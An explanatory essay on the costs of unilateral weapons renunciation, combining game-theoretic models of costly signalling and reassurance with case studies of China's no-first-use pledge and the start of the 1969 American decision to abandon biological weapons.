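# Unilateral weapons renunciations and what they cost the states that made them

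## What counts as a unilateral renunciation, and how to measure its cost

States mostly limit their weapons through negotiation, in which each rival agrees to give something up and neither acts until the other has signed. Sometimes, however, a state gives up a weapon, or one way of using it, while its rivals keep theirs and have promised nothing in return. In November 1969, for example, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would abandon biological weapons, without first reaching an agreement with Moscow. Every such renunciation raises the question of whether a state is worse off for giving up a weapon that its rival keeps.

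Whether a state loses by giving up a weapon unilaterally depends on what the weapon did for it and how its rival interprets the decision. The common-sense view is that it does lose, and a well-known piece of game theory seems to support this.

### Capabilities, uses and treaties

A state makes a unilateral renunciation when it gives up a weapon, or a use of it, without making the step depend on rivals doing the same. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, use nearly the same definition. Their "unilateral initiatives" are measures that one state or a group of states takes to reduce or eliminate arsenals "without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". The renouncing state may well hope for a matching step from its rival, and even press for one, but it doesn't wait for it. Some cases combine a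 unilateral renunciation with a conditional offer. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, he promised to hold off until the new year whatever Washington did, and offered to continue for longer if the Americans stopped too.

Some states renounce a capability by destroying the weapon or never building it, so that nobody can use it without first building it. Nixon's decision on biological weapons was of this kind. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs it had built around 1990. By 1996 Ukraine had sent the Soviet nuclear warheads left on its territory to Russia, and in 2003 Libya abandoned a nuclear program that had not yet produced a bomb. In 1991, without a treaty, President George H. W. Bush ordered most short-range American nuclear weapons brought home from abroad, and Gorbachev announced his own cuts within days.

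Other states renounce only certain uses of a weapon and keep the weapon itself. China pledged never to use nuclear weapons first on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, and India adopted a similar policy after its 1998 tests. A no-first-use pledge limits a state to using nuclear weapons in reply to an attack, normally a nuclear one. Halts to testing also belong in this category because the state keeps its arsenal. Examples include Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests and the American commitment of 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Nixon's 1969 statement contained both kinds of renunciation. He gave up biological weapons altogether, but kept the chemical stockpile and promised only not to use it first.

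A state can also join a treaty that its rivals stay out of. Most of the world's states joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States did not, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026. For Estonia's defense planning against a Russian attack, membership had the same effect as a promise made alone, even though the treaty has more than a hundred members. More recently, governments and companies have put limits on artificial intelligence that their competitors do not share.

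These differences affect what a renunciation costs. A government that has only promised not to use a weapon can reverse its decision quickly, unlike one that has destroyed its stockpile. This makes renouncing use safer if things go wrong, but it also makes rivals less inclined to believe the promise.

### The argument that going first must lose

Scholars of cooperation between states usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, according to a 2006 review of the political scientist Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Here, cooperating means giving up the weapon and defecting means keeping it. The table shows one state's payoffs, taken from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020). Its lower half shows the stag hunt, a different game discussed below.

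| Game and own choice | Rival gives the weapon up | Rival keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, give up | 1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, keep | 2 | 0 |
| Stag hunt, give up | 2 | −1 |
| Stag hunt, keep | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival gives up the weapon, a state gets 2 by keeping its own and 1 by giving it up. If the rival keeps the weapon, the state gets 0 by keeping its own and −1 by giving it up. Keeping the weapon is better in either case, so both states keep it and get 0, though both would prefer the 1 they would get if both gave it up. A state that disarms alone gets −1, the worst result.

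Reciprocity is the standard way out when the game repeats. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, showed how it can lead to cooperation over many rounds, provided each side can tell whether the other has cooperated or cheated. But reciprocity works because each player can punish cheating by going back to the weapon, and a state that has unconditionally destroyed its weapon can't do this. On this reasoning, a unilateral renunciation is a worse idea in a long rivalry than in a short one.

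The argument so far depends on the −1 for disarming alone, which is right only if the weapon gives a state that holds it a real advantage over a state that doesn't. Most real disputes over renunciation are about the size of that payoff. If the generals would never use the weapon, or another weapon could do most of the same jobs, disarming alone brings no military loss. The payoff then rises to 0, and the money saved pushes it above 0. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because giving up the weapon is now the better reply to a rival who keeps his. Jervis (1978) made the general point that even within a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm and exploiting others brings little gain.

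The 1983 article *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are both usually inadequate models of conflict between states. That may well be true, but the two games are still useful for finding out what a claim about renunciation assumes.

### Why a rival might become less dangerous

Many rivals are merely frightened, although the prisoner's dilemma assumes they would like to exploit a disarmed neighbour. Jervis's subject was the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. They arm in response, the first state takes this as confirmation of its fears, and two governments that wanted nothing from each other can end up at war. Jervis thought the problem milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.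 If so, giving up a plainly offensive weapon can make a state somewhat safer, because its rival has less to fear.

Yoder and Haynes represent a frightened but harmless state with the stag hunt payoffs. Such a state prefers mutual restraint (2) to taking advantage of the other side (1), but it can't see whether its rival is also harmless. If t is the probability it assigns to the rival being harmless, giving the weapon up is worth 2t − (1 − t) and keeping it is worth t, so in a single round it should disarm only when t is above one half. Below that, two harmless states will keep arming against each other.

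Reassuring words won't raise t, because a hostile government would say the same things. A costly signal might, since it is an act that a state without the stated intent would be unwilling to take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by giving up something now that they will not get back, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for instance through punishment by voters. Fearon was thinking mainly of commitments and threats, but the distinction also applies to renunciations. Blowing up missile silos sinks a cost, and signing a treaty ties hands, though Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, points out that institutions can work as signals too.

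*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. A government pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word. Converting a weapons plant into a vaccine factory would be an example, since the government recovers the money only if the factory goes on making vaccines. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high.

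For reassurance, expense alone is not enough, because the signal must hurt a hostile state more than a harmless one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a model around that condition. The game has two rounds, and the first is worth some fraction or multiple of the second. With the payoffs in the table, and a one-in-three chance that the rival is harmless, the logic runs like this:

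- A hostile state gains 1, times the first-round stakes, by defecting straight away. If it behaves well instead, it has a one-in-three chance of fooling a harmless partner in round two, for a prize of 2. It will fake good behaviour when the first-round stakes are below two thirds.
- A harmless state expects to lose a third of the first-round stakes by cooperating, because its partner is probably hostile. Against that it has a one-in-three chance of winning a trusting partner in round two, again worth 2. It will take the risk when the stakes are below 2.

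When the size of the gesture is between two thirds and 2, only harmless states cooperate, so cooperation proves good intent. Kydd shows that such a range exists however low the initial trust is. A smaller gesture proves nothing because hostile states would make it too, and a larger one is more than a sensible government will risk.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for sums of about a dollar. The software assigned each player to be "benign" or "hostile" and told both players the probability that their partner was benign. As Kydd predicted, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest, and benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when first-round stakes had been moderate. But they cooperated far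 less than the theory predicts. Where initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at moderate stakes. Students may behave differently from heads of government, but Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is hard to dismiss.

People also weigh good and bad news unequally. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents readily took another state's mobilization of a small part of its army as evidence of hostility but were sceptical of its conciliatory gestures. Officials can react the same way, sometimes with reason. President Ronald Reagan dismissed Gorbachev's test moratorium partly because he thought the Soviets had already finished their tests. If he was right, Moscow gave up little, so the moratorium could prove little, and renunciations of that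 kind are the least likely to change a rival's mind.

### Osgood's plan

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, made the best-known attempt to turn one-sided restraint into a strategy. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported a talk he gave to a student disarmament group. He told them that every move in the cold war produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image" on the other side. He concluded that if the two powers responded so readily to each other's threats, they might respond to each other's concessions as well.

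Osgood set out his plan, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance, invites the other to respond however it likes, and carries out the step on schedule even if no response has come. The next step is larger if the rival reciprocates, but the steps shrink or stop if it takes advantage. Osgood insisted that the initiating state keep its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy knew the book, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, and in June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states refrained. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

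GRIT and Kydd's model differ somewhat on small steps. Osgood wanted to begin with them for safety, but in Kydd's model a hostile state will readily imitate them, and the Purdue players treated them accordingly. Osgood would presumably answer that a long run of small steps, carried out on time and without reward, adds up to a large sacrifice. Gorbachev's moratorium is a fair test of that idea, because he renewed it several times while Washington continued its nuclear tests.

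### A formula for the cost

The arguments so far can go into one line of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that the feared attack comes if the state keeps the weapon, and q the chance that it comes if the state renounces it. Let L1 be the loss the state would suffer in that attack with the weapon, and L0 the loss without it. Let S be the money saved. Then

net cost = q × L0 − p × L1 − S

The first term is the state's expected loss after renunciation, the second is its expected loss had it not renounced, and the saving is subtracted from the total. A negative result means the state gained by renouncing. The next table uses invented numbers in arbitrary units.

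| Invented case | p | q | L0 | L1 | S | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon hardly matters | 5% | 5% | 100 | 90 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The weapon would limit the damage greatly | 5% | 5% | 100 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| The weapon hardly limits damage, but deters a little | 5% | 6% | 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Giving the weapon up calms the rival | 5% | 4% | 100 | 90 | 1 | −1.5 |

In the top row, the expected loss is 5 without the weapon (5 percent of 100) and 4.5 with it (5 percent of 90). Giving up the weapon adds 0.5 to the expected loss but saves 1, so the state ends up 0.5 better off. In the second row, the weapon would have prevented more than half the damage, and giving it up leaves the state 2 worse off.

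The third row differs from the first only in that an attack is one percentage point more likely, yet a gain of 0.5 has become a loss of 0.5. Rewriting q × L0 − p × L1 as p × (L0 − L1) + (q − p) × L0 shows why. The first part measures how useful the weapon would be in an attack, and a good substitute shrinks it towards zero. The second part measures deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected losses too high. Here any change in probability is multiplied by the whole loss, L0. In the first row, the state breaks even if q rises to 5.5 percent, but nobody can estimate the chance of a war to within half a percentage point. The formula can therefore show where people disagree about a weapon that deters catastrophic attacks, but it won't settle the disagreement. It comes close to doing so only when the weapon deters nobody.

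The prisoner's dilemma argument is essentially that real cases look like the second and third rows. People who stress the security dilemma expect some to look like the fourth.

The formula covers military and financial costs, and its single financial term, S, combines several amounts. Renunciation usually saves money, and Bidgood and Revill think that a promise to cut the deficit made the 1991 reductions more attractive to Bush. But it also costs money to destroy weapons, to buy any substitute the state needs, and to carry out verification, which means checking by inspection or surveillance that a state has kept its promise. These expenses are subtracted from S and can make it negative.

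Diplomatic effects should be assessed separately. A renouncing state may gain goodwill or a stronger position in treaty talks. It also gives up something it could have traded for concessions, and it may alarm allies who relied on the weapon. In an essay annexed to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao mentions the worry in Asia that an American no-first-use pledge might embolden China to attack American allies with conventional forces.

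A state that later wants the weapon back faces a cost of reversal, which depends on the kind of renunciation it made. It can withdraw a promise with a speech. Leaving a treaty requires a notice period and causes some embarrassment. Rebuilding a capability can take years, during which the state already faces the danger that prompted the reversal. If the state in the top row had a 10 percent chance of having to rebuild at a cost of 20, its expected cost of rebuilding would be 2, turning its gain of 0.5 into a net cost of 1.5. Even easy reversals can cause lasting distrust. Nikita Khrushchev began a Soviet test moratorium in 1958 and abruptly broke it three years later. Bidgood and Revill report that Reagan administration officials still remembered this in 1985 and were determined not to let Moscow fool them again.

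### Why the historical record is hard to read

We can't observe any of these quantities directly, because measuring the cost of a renunciation requires knowing what would probably have happened had the state kept the weapon. An attack after a renunciation might have happened anyway, and peace after one is even weaker evidence of its effect. Suppose renouncing a weapon doubles the risk of attack from 5 to 10 percent, which would make it a very bad choice for most states. Nine out of ten states that renounced the weapon would still not be attacked, and could conclude that they had chosen well. A dozen or so cases are too few to reveal a difference of that size.

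Sometimes it is unclear whether a state gave anything up. Russia declared in 2019 that it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles before the United States did. In another of the annexed essays, Dmitry Stefanovich is broadly sympathetic to that moratorium but concedes that the absence of Russian missiles can be read as a sign that Russia lacks the industrial capacity to build them.

Selection effects also complicate the measurement, because states tend to give up the weapons they value least. The United States had a large nuclear arsenal when it abandoned biological weapons, and Nixon's National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". Bidgood and Revill conclude from their three cases that unilateral initiatives may be more viable where the development or production of a weapon has already levelled off. Governments choose to renounce when L0 is close to L1 and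 they expect q to stay near p. The record is therefore full of renunciations in which states lost little, and it is poor evidence about what a state would lose by giving up a weapon it depended on.

Selective memory creates a bias in the other direction. People remember renunciations that end in invasion and forget those after which nothing happens, so the cases that come to mind in an argument are not a fair sample even of the cases that exist. Ukraine and Libya are the usual examples. Both acted under heavy outside pressure, so they are less likely than most to have picked a weapon they thought worthless. That pressure also makes it harder to separate the effect of losing the weapon from the effect of being a weak state with powerful enemies.

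## China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, 1964 to 2026

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The same day, the government promised in its *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) that China would not strike first with nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The pledge made no exception for an invasion, a losing war or a conventional attack on the weapons themselves.

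The Chinese government also proposed a world summit at which the nuclear powers would agree not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries or each other, but its own 1964 pledge did not depend on other countries taking part. China still wants others to join it, and in July 2024 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated the pledge in a new no-first-use initiative.

The pledge covered only use, so China remained free to build as many weapons as it liked and keep them ready to fire. China offered no inspections.

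### Why the promise was cheap

Striking first helps a state only if it destroys enough enemy weapons to weaken the retaliation, and China could not come close to doing that. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) cites estimates of about 75 Chinese warheads a decade after the first test and perhaps 151 in 1985, when the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. China had no missile that could reach Moscow or Washington until the early 1980s, and its bombers could reach no farther than Japan or the Russian Far East. A Chinese first strike would have brought overwhelming retaliation, so giving up that option would have made little difference to China's losses in a nuclear war.

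Mao Zedong didn't think he needed the right to use nuclear weapons first. He wanted the bomb to stop other countries from using nuclear weapons against China or bullying it with the threat of them, and he thought a handful would be enough. "When I have six atomic bombs, no one can bomb my cities," he reportedly told the French writer André Malraux. He expected to win ground wars with manpower.

The pledge did rule out one important option, the first use of small nuclear weapons on the battlefield. When the United States feared that the Soviet army would overrun Central Europe, it built such weapons and planned to use them. China faced a Soviet army on its own northern border from the mid-1960s and could have done the same. By the mid-1980s it had developed a neutron bomb, a low-yield weapon well suited to stopping columns of tanks, but never deployed it. Fravel and Medeiros don't know why,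 but suggest that China's leaders may have been unwilling to let field commanders decide when to fire. Whatever the reason, if the pledge weakened China militarily during the Cold War, it probably did so by ruling out this option. China relied instead on a very large army and a plan for a long war on its own soil.

### The crisis of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. In *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a study for the research organisation CNA, Gerson (2010) explains the ambush as a warning to the Soviet Union, which had been massing troops on the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders took it as plain aggression. Larger forces fought on the island on 15 March, and over the following months Soviet officials alternated between offering talks and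 hinting that they might use nuclear weapons, especially in a surgical strike on China's nuclear facilities.

Beijing dismissed the hints at first. Then, on 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a pre-emptive strike on China. The Soviet leaders may have been serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* describes American intelligence reports that they were considering an attack on Chinese nuclear facilities.

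When Moscow proposed negotiations again a few weeks later, Beijing accepted. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October the leadership had fled the capital, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. No attack came. The two sides began negotiating that month and took more than a decade to reach a conclusive settlement, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023).

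Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent act rather than to deter it from acting. The Soviet Union did force China to negotiate, but it gained little else.

A declared right to strike first would probably not have helped Beijing, because China could not have disarmed the Soviet Union or even hit its capital. Gerson finds that China's leaders had so little confidence in their few bombs that they relied on manpower and the prospect of an endless land war to deter a nuclear attack. The bomb also appears to have played no part in their decision to start the fighting.

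The best argument on the other side is that the pledge, taken literally, would have ruled out a nuclear reply if Soviet aircraft had destroyed China's nuclear plants with conventional explosives. A threat to answer such a raid with whatever bombs survived might have made Soviet planners hesitate, but it might also have made them attack sooner. The National Security Archive (2001), introducing a collection of declassified American documents on the crisis, describes Moscow as already worried about China's nuclear potential. It would have been more worried if China had openly reserved the right to strike first.

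The pledge didn't make China any safer in 1969, though. Soviet leaders had known about it for five years and still considered a pre-emptive strike.

### A force built to strike second

For three decades after its first test, China kept a small arsenal that was largely consistent with a sincere pledge. Fravel and Medeiros attribute the arsenal's size not to the pledge but to the beliefs of Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping, which they think also explain the pledge. Both leaders thought nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring nuclear attack and resisting blackmail. In 1978 Deng gave instructions to keep the weapons "few but capable".

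Disorder in the army also held back China's nuclear force. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and state, shut down military research after 1966, and the missile force did not publish its first operating regulations until the early 1980s. Poverty is a weaker explanation, because defence took between 14 and 26 percent of government spending from 1967 to 1982, and China had two types of medium-range missile ready for mass production but chose to build them slowly.

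The pledge had a clearer effect on planning. Chinese military texts describe only one kind of nuclear operation, the counterstrike, and a principle called *houfa zhiren*, "striking after the enemy has struck". In a 2006 army textbook, the counterstrike begins "only after the enemy implements a nuclear strike against us". Because some of these texts circulated only inside the military, Fravel and Medeiros conclude that the pledge is a real constraint on operations. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it couldn't fire them at short notice. That delay is acceptable only to a country that plans to absorb a first strike before responding.

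A state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs weapons that can survive an enemy's first strike, and China's might well not have. Crews had to roll most of the missiles out of caves, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before launch. The few that could reach the United States, reportedly four in the early 1990s, stood in fixed silos. The bombers had no shelters, the one missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol, and the country had no system to warn it of incoming missiles. Keeping the arsenal small saved money, but for most of the Cold War it also created a serious risk that an enemy could destroy the whole force in one attack.

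China gradually corrected this. It began deploying solid-fuelled long-range missiles on trucks in 2008, and Fravel and Medeiros judged that by 2010 it could arguably retaliate against any of its nuclear adversaries, which had been its aim since 1964.

### The argument inside China

During the 2000s, the Chinese army debated whether to drop the pledge or attach conditions to it, because strategists had begun to worry about an attack without nuclear weapons. American sensors might find China's missiles, accurate conventional weapons might destroy most of them, and missile defences might intercept the rest. Since the United States would not have used a nuclear weapon, the pledge would bar China from replying with one. The government kept the policy, but some military writers held that a conventional attack on nuclear forces, or on a target like the Three Gorges Dam, could justify a nuclear response.

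*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025), written at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California, describes a 2004 manual for China's missile force. The manual lists circumstances for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear installations or big cities, invasion, and threats to the regime. In these cases it recommends threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also reaffirms no first use, apparently on the view that a threat breaks the pledge only if it is carried out. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the passage may be a bluff intended to deter conventional attack.

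Those who want to abandon the pledge argue that it has neither improved China's security nor softened American containment, and that it would leave China passive in a war over Taiwan. Retired Major General Pan Zhenqiang, who disagrees with them, says they are a minority, though nationalism has made the view popular with the public and with some officers. Supporters of the pledge reply that dropping it would draw China into the kind of arms race that drained the Soviet Union. They also doubt that dropping it would work, since Russia gave up its own no-first-use policy in 1993 and NATO expanded regardless. The United States, which has a much larger arsenal, might still enter a war over Taiwan if China dropped the pledge.

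Outsiders watch closely for the no-first-use pledge in China's official documents. When the government left it out of a 2013 defence white paper, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment took the omission as one of several signs that China might be moving away from the policy. Yao Yunzhu, a retired major general, soon replied that the paper had a different format from earlier ones and that the policy had not changed. Later white papers restored the pledge.

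The remaining vagueness is useful to Beijing, which gets the benefit without formally giving anything up. An American commander who isn't sure how China would respond to the bombing of a missile base has a reason not to bomb it. But each published exception makes the unconditional promise of 1964 a little harder to believe.

### Do threats of first use work?

The Chinese argument over no first use is a version of the general one. Critics say the policy gives up deterrence, because an enemy with a stronger army can attack without fearing a nuclear reply, and leverage in any crisis short of war. The United States has the further problem of allies who rely on its nuclear weapons for protection against conventional attack. Defenders of the policy answer that starting a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent would be suicidal, and that opponents seldom believe the threat.

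Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested part of this in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They collected more than 200 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons about 32 percent. After accounting for other differences between the cases, they found no detectable advantage from having nuclear weapons. Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing disputed territory and that using one to punish a refusal would do the attacker far too much harm.

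Matthew Kroenig reached a very different result the same year in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He examined the 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and counted each side of each pair of opponents separately, for a total of 52 observations. The side with the larger arsenal achieved its aims 54 percent of the time, against roughly 15 percent for the side with the smaller arsenal. Kroenig treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which the state that would suffer less in a war can take more of them, so its opponent tends to back down first.

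The studies conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get what it demands from any other state. Kroenig asked whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power, and he counted successful defence as well as successful demands. Both datasets have weaknesses. Leaders often issue an open threat only after quieter pressure has failed, so the easiest successes may be missing from Sechser and Fuhrmann's list, although they tried to correct for this. Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises, and when one side of a pair wins the other has usually lost, so he has much less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would give.

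Neither study quite addresses whether a state should promise no first use. People who want to keep the first-use option mostly want it to deter an invasion, and a poor record at extracting concessions doesn't show that nuclear weapons are poor at deterring invasions. Kroenig's finding concerns the size of arsenals. If he is right, China lost bargaining power in 1969 because its arsenal was smaller than the Soviet Union's, and dropping the pledge would not have restored any of that power. The Soviet success that year fits his pattern, though the threat of nuclear war achieved only the opening of talks.

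More recent evidence is limited. According to Cheng, Chinese researchers studying the war in Ukraine have found Russia's nuclear threats only partly successful and not especially credible.

### Why the pledge earns little credit

The Soviet Union promised no first use in 1982 while its military planned for first use, and Fravel and Medeiros think this experience has made many American strategists wary of China's promise too. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of US Strategic Command, said more than once that he could drive a truck through China's policy.

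Foreign governments can't inspect China's intentions, and a state can easily make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. Song Minghang, a graduate student in Shanghai whom Cheng quotes, says any country facing destruction would drop its doctrine and do whatever it had to. An American planner who agrees will prepare for Chinese first use in a desperate war over Taiwan, where the pledge would matter most. That planner has little reason to buy fewer weapons or station them further away because of what China said in 1964.

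American disbelief also limits how much China gives up by making the pledge. If American commanders suspect that China might use nuclear weapons if it were losing a conventional war, they will be careful not to defeat it too badly, and China keeps some of the deterrence it nominally gave up. But they don't seem to disbelieve the pledge completely. Cheng expects that the United States would have to act more cautiously in a conventional war if China openly abandoned the pledge. If so, the pledge now gives the United States some freedom of action, which is a real disadvantage for China. Both this freedom and the reassurance the pledge provides increase as a rival believes it more.

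Observable behaviour does more than wording to make a no-first-use pledge credible. Storing warheads apart from missiles, keeping the force small and leaving most of it off alert all make a surprise attack harder, but these are the parts of China's nuclear posture that have changed most since 2020.

### More warheads and faster launch

The table's estimates of the Chinese arsenal come from different organisations, and the 2009 figure covers only deployed warheads, but these differences are too small to explain the recent change.

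| Year | Estimated warheads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | about 75 | Fravel and Medeiros |
| 1985 | up to 151 | Fravel and Medeiros |
| 2009 | 121 to 160 | Fravel and Medeiros |
| 2020 | about 200 | Pentagon |
| 2024 | about 600 | Pentagon |
| 2025 | low 600s | Pentagon |
| 2030 (forecast) | about 1,000 | Pentagon |

Good analysts did not foresee how much China's arsenal would grow. In 2010, Fravel and Medeiros found little evidence that China planned to have more than 500 weapons. The Belfer Center's 2015 policy brief *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* forecast a modest expansion and "limited ambiguity" about the pledge. Its forecast about the pledge has held up much better than its forecast about the arsenal.

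In 2021 outside analysts found three fields of new missile silos in northern and western China. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports a Pentagon assessment from December 2025 that China has loaded about 100 of these silos with solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles. The new silos and some additions at older sites total 350 launchers, on top of about 140 that China already had. The Pentagon also thinks warhead production has slowed. China still appears to store most warheads separately from its missiles, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that about 24 were now mounted.

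In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It repeated the 1964 pledge, still without conditions, and said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but did not indicate what that level is. Mokry (2026), in *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*, notes that it contains no force numbers, ceilings or verification measures.

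A larger arsenal doesn't by itself contradict the pledge. A country that plans to fire only after a nuclear attack needs more missiles than one that plans to fire first, because it expects to lose many of them in the attack and must then get the rest past American missile defences. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, accepts this explanation and sees the white paper as a tacit admission that China is expanding its arsenal to strengthen a defensive posture. Other analysts think China wants more freedom to fight a conventional war over Taiwan, or the status that comes with a big arsenal. The same missiles would serve all of these purposes, so their number can't show which explanation is right.

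Early warning is a harder case. The white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities that China is improving. The Pentagon says that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first enemy warhead exploded. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the Chinese wording does not confirm this. Still, China is believed to have three early-warning satellites and several large radars, and in December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. A Chinese strategy textbook of 1987 already expressed hope for something similar.

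Scholars disagree about whether launch on warning would break the pledge. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, class it as a first-use posture. Cheng treats it as a change in readiness that can coexist with the pledge, and adds that Chinese missile units still exercise on the assumption that an enemy has already struck, sometimes in simulated radioactive contamination. If the warning is correct, Cheng's argument is stronger, because the enemy has launched nuclear weapons and China is replying. But if radar operators mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, or saw an attack where there was none, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons while believing that it had kept its word.

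When China kept its warheads in storage and its missiles in caves, it was almost impossible for it to launch on a false alarm. Silos make that mistake more likely, because an enemy knows where they are and could destroy the missiles if China waits to launch. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to decide. The danger depends on choices China has not disclosed, such as how many silos it will keep on alert and whether it will require both satellites and radar to confirm an attack before launching.

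## The American decision to give up biological weapons, 1969 to 1970

In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stock over the next three years. China's pledge, by contrast, only limited how it could use weapons that it kept. Nixon made his decision even though the CIA could tell him little about what the Soviets had. The government has since released most of the papers, including the minutes of the decisive meeting, so we know unusually well what officials thought the weapons were worth.

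### What the United States had

The United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. By 1969 it had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. It held agents to kill people, incapacitants to make them ill for a time, and agents to ruin crops. The stocks for use against people were small, and all of them decayed, so the Army had to keep replacing them.

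Officials were much less sure what the weapons were for. In October 1969 the National Security Council staff described the lethal agents as strategic weapons against whole populations and found that they had "no clearly defined military utility". The United States had already promised not to use lethal agents first, but it had kept the option of using incapacitants and crop agents first if the president approved. The staff found no coherent national policy on biological weapons.

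However, the program was not a technical failure. Jonathan Tucker notes in *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of a history of the program, that the program had just come to fruition after 25 years of work.

### Seven months of review

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird started the review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was worried about the chemical and biological programs, the policy behind them and how the government presented them to the public. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and opponents of the war had begun to attack the chemical and biological programs as a whole. The Army had also embarrassed itself at home, notably in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near its test site in Utah. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare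 Programs*, says Laird acted in anticipation of more criticism.

On 28 May Kissinger (1969), in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, ordered a study of the threat, the possible uses of the weapons, the aims of research and the American position on arms control. He asked a group of officials from several departments to report by 5 September.

The president's science advisers finished a study of their own that summer. They recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare entirely, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed these recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, also gave him studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little use.

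Laird had asked every interested part of his department to contribute, and according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the documents, Kissinger had to extend the Pentagon's deadline by a month. The department then produced two conflicting papers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep biological weapons, while Laird's own office wanted only defensive research, and every other agency agreed with Laird.

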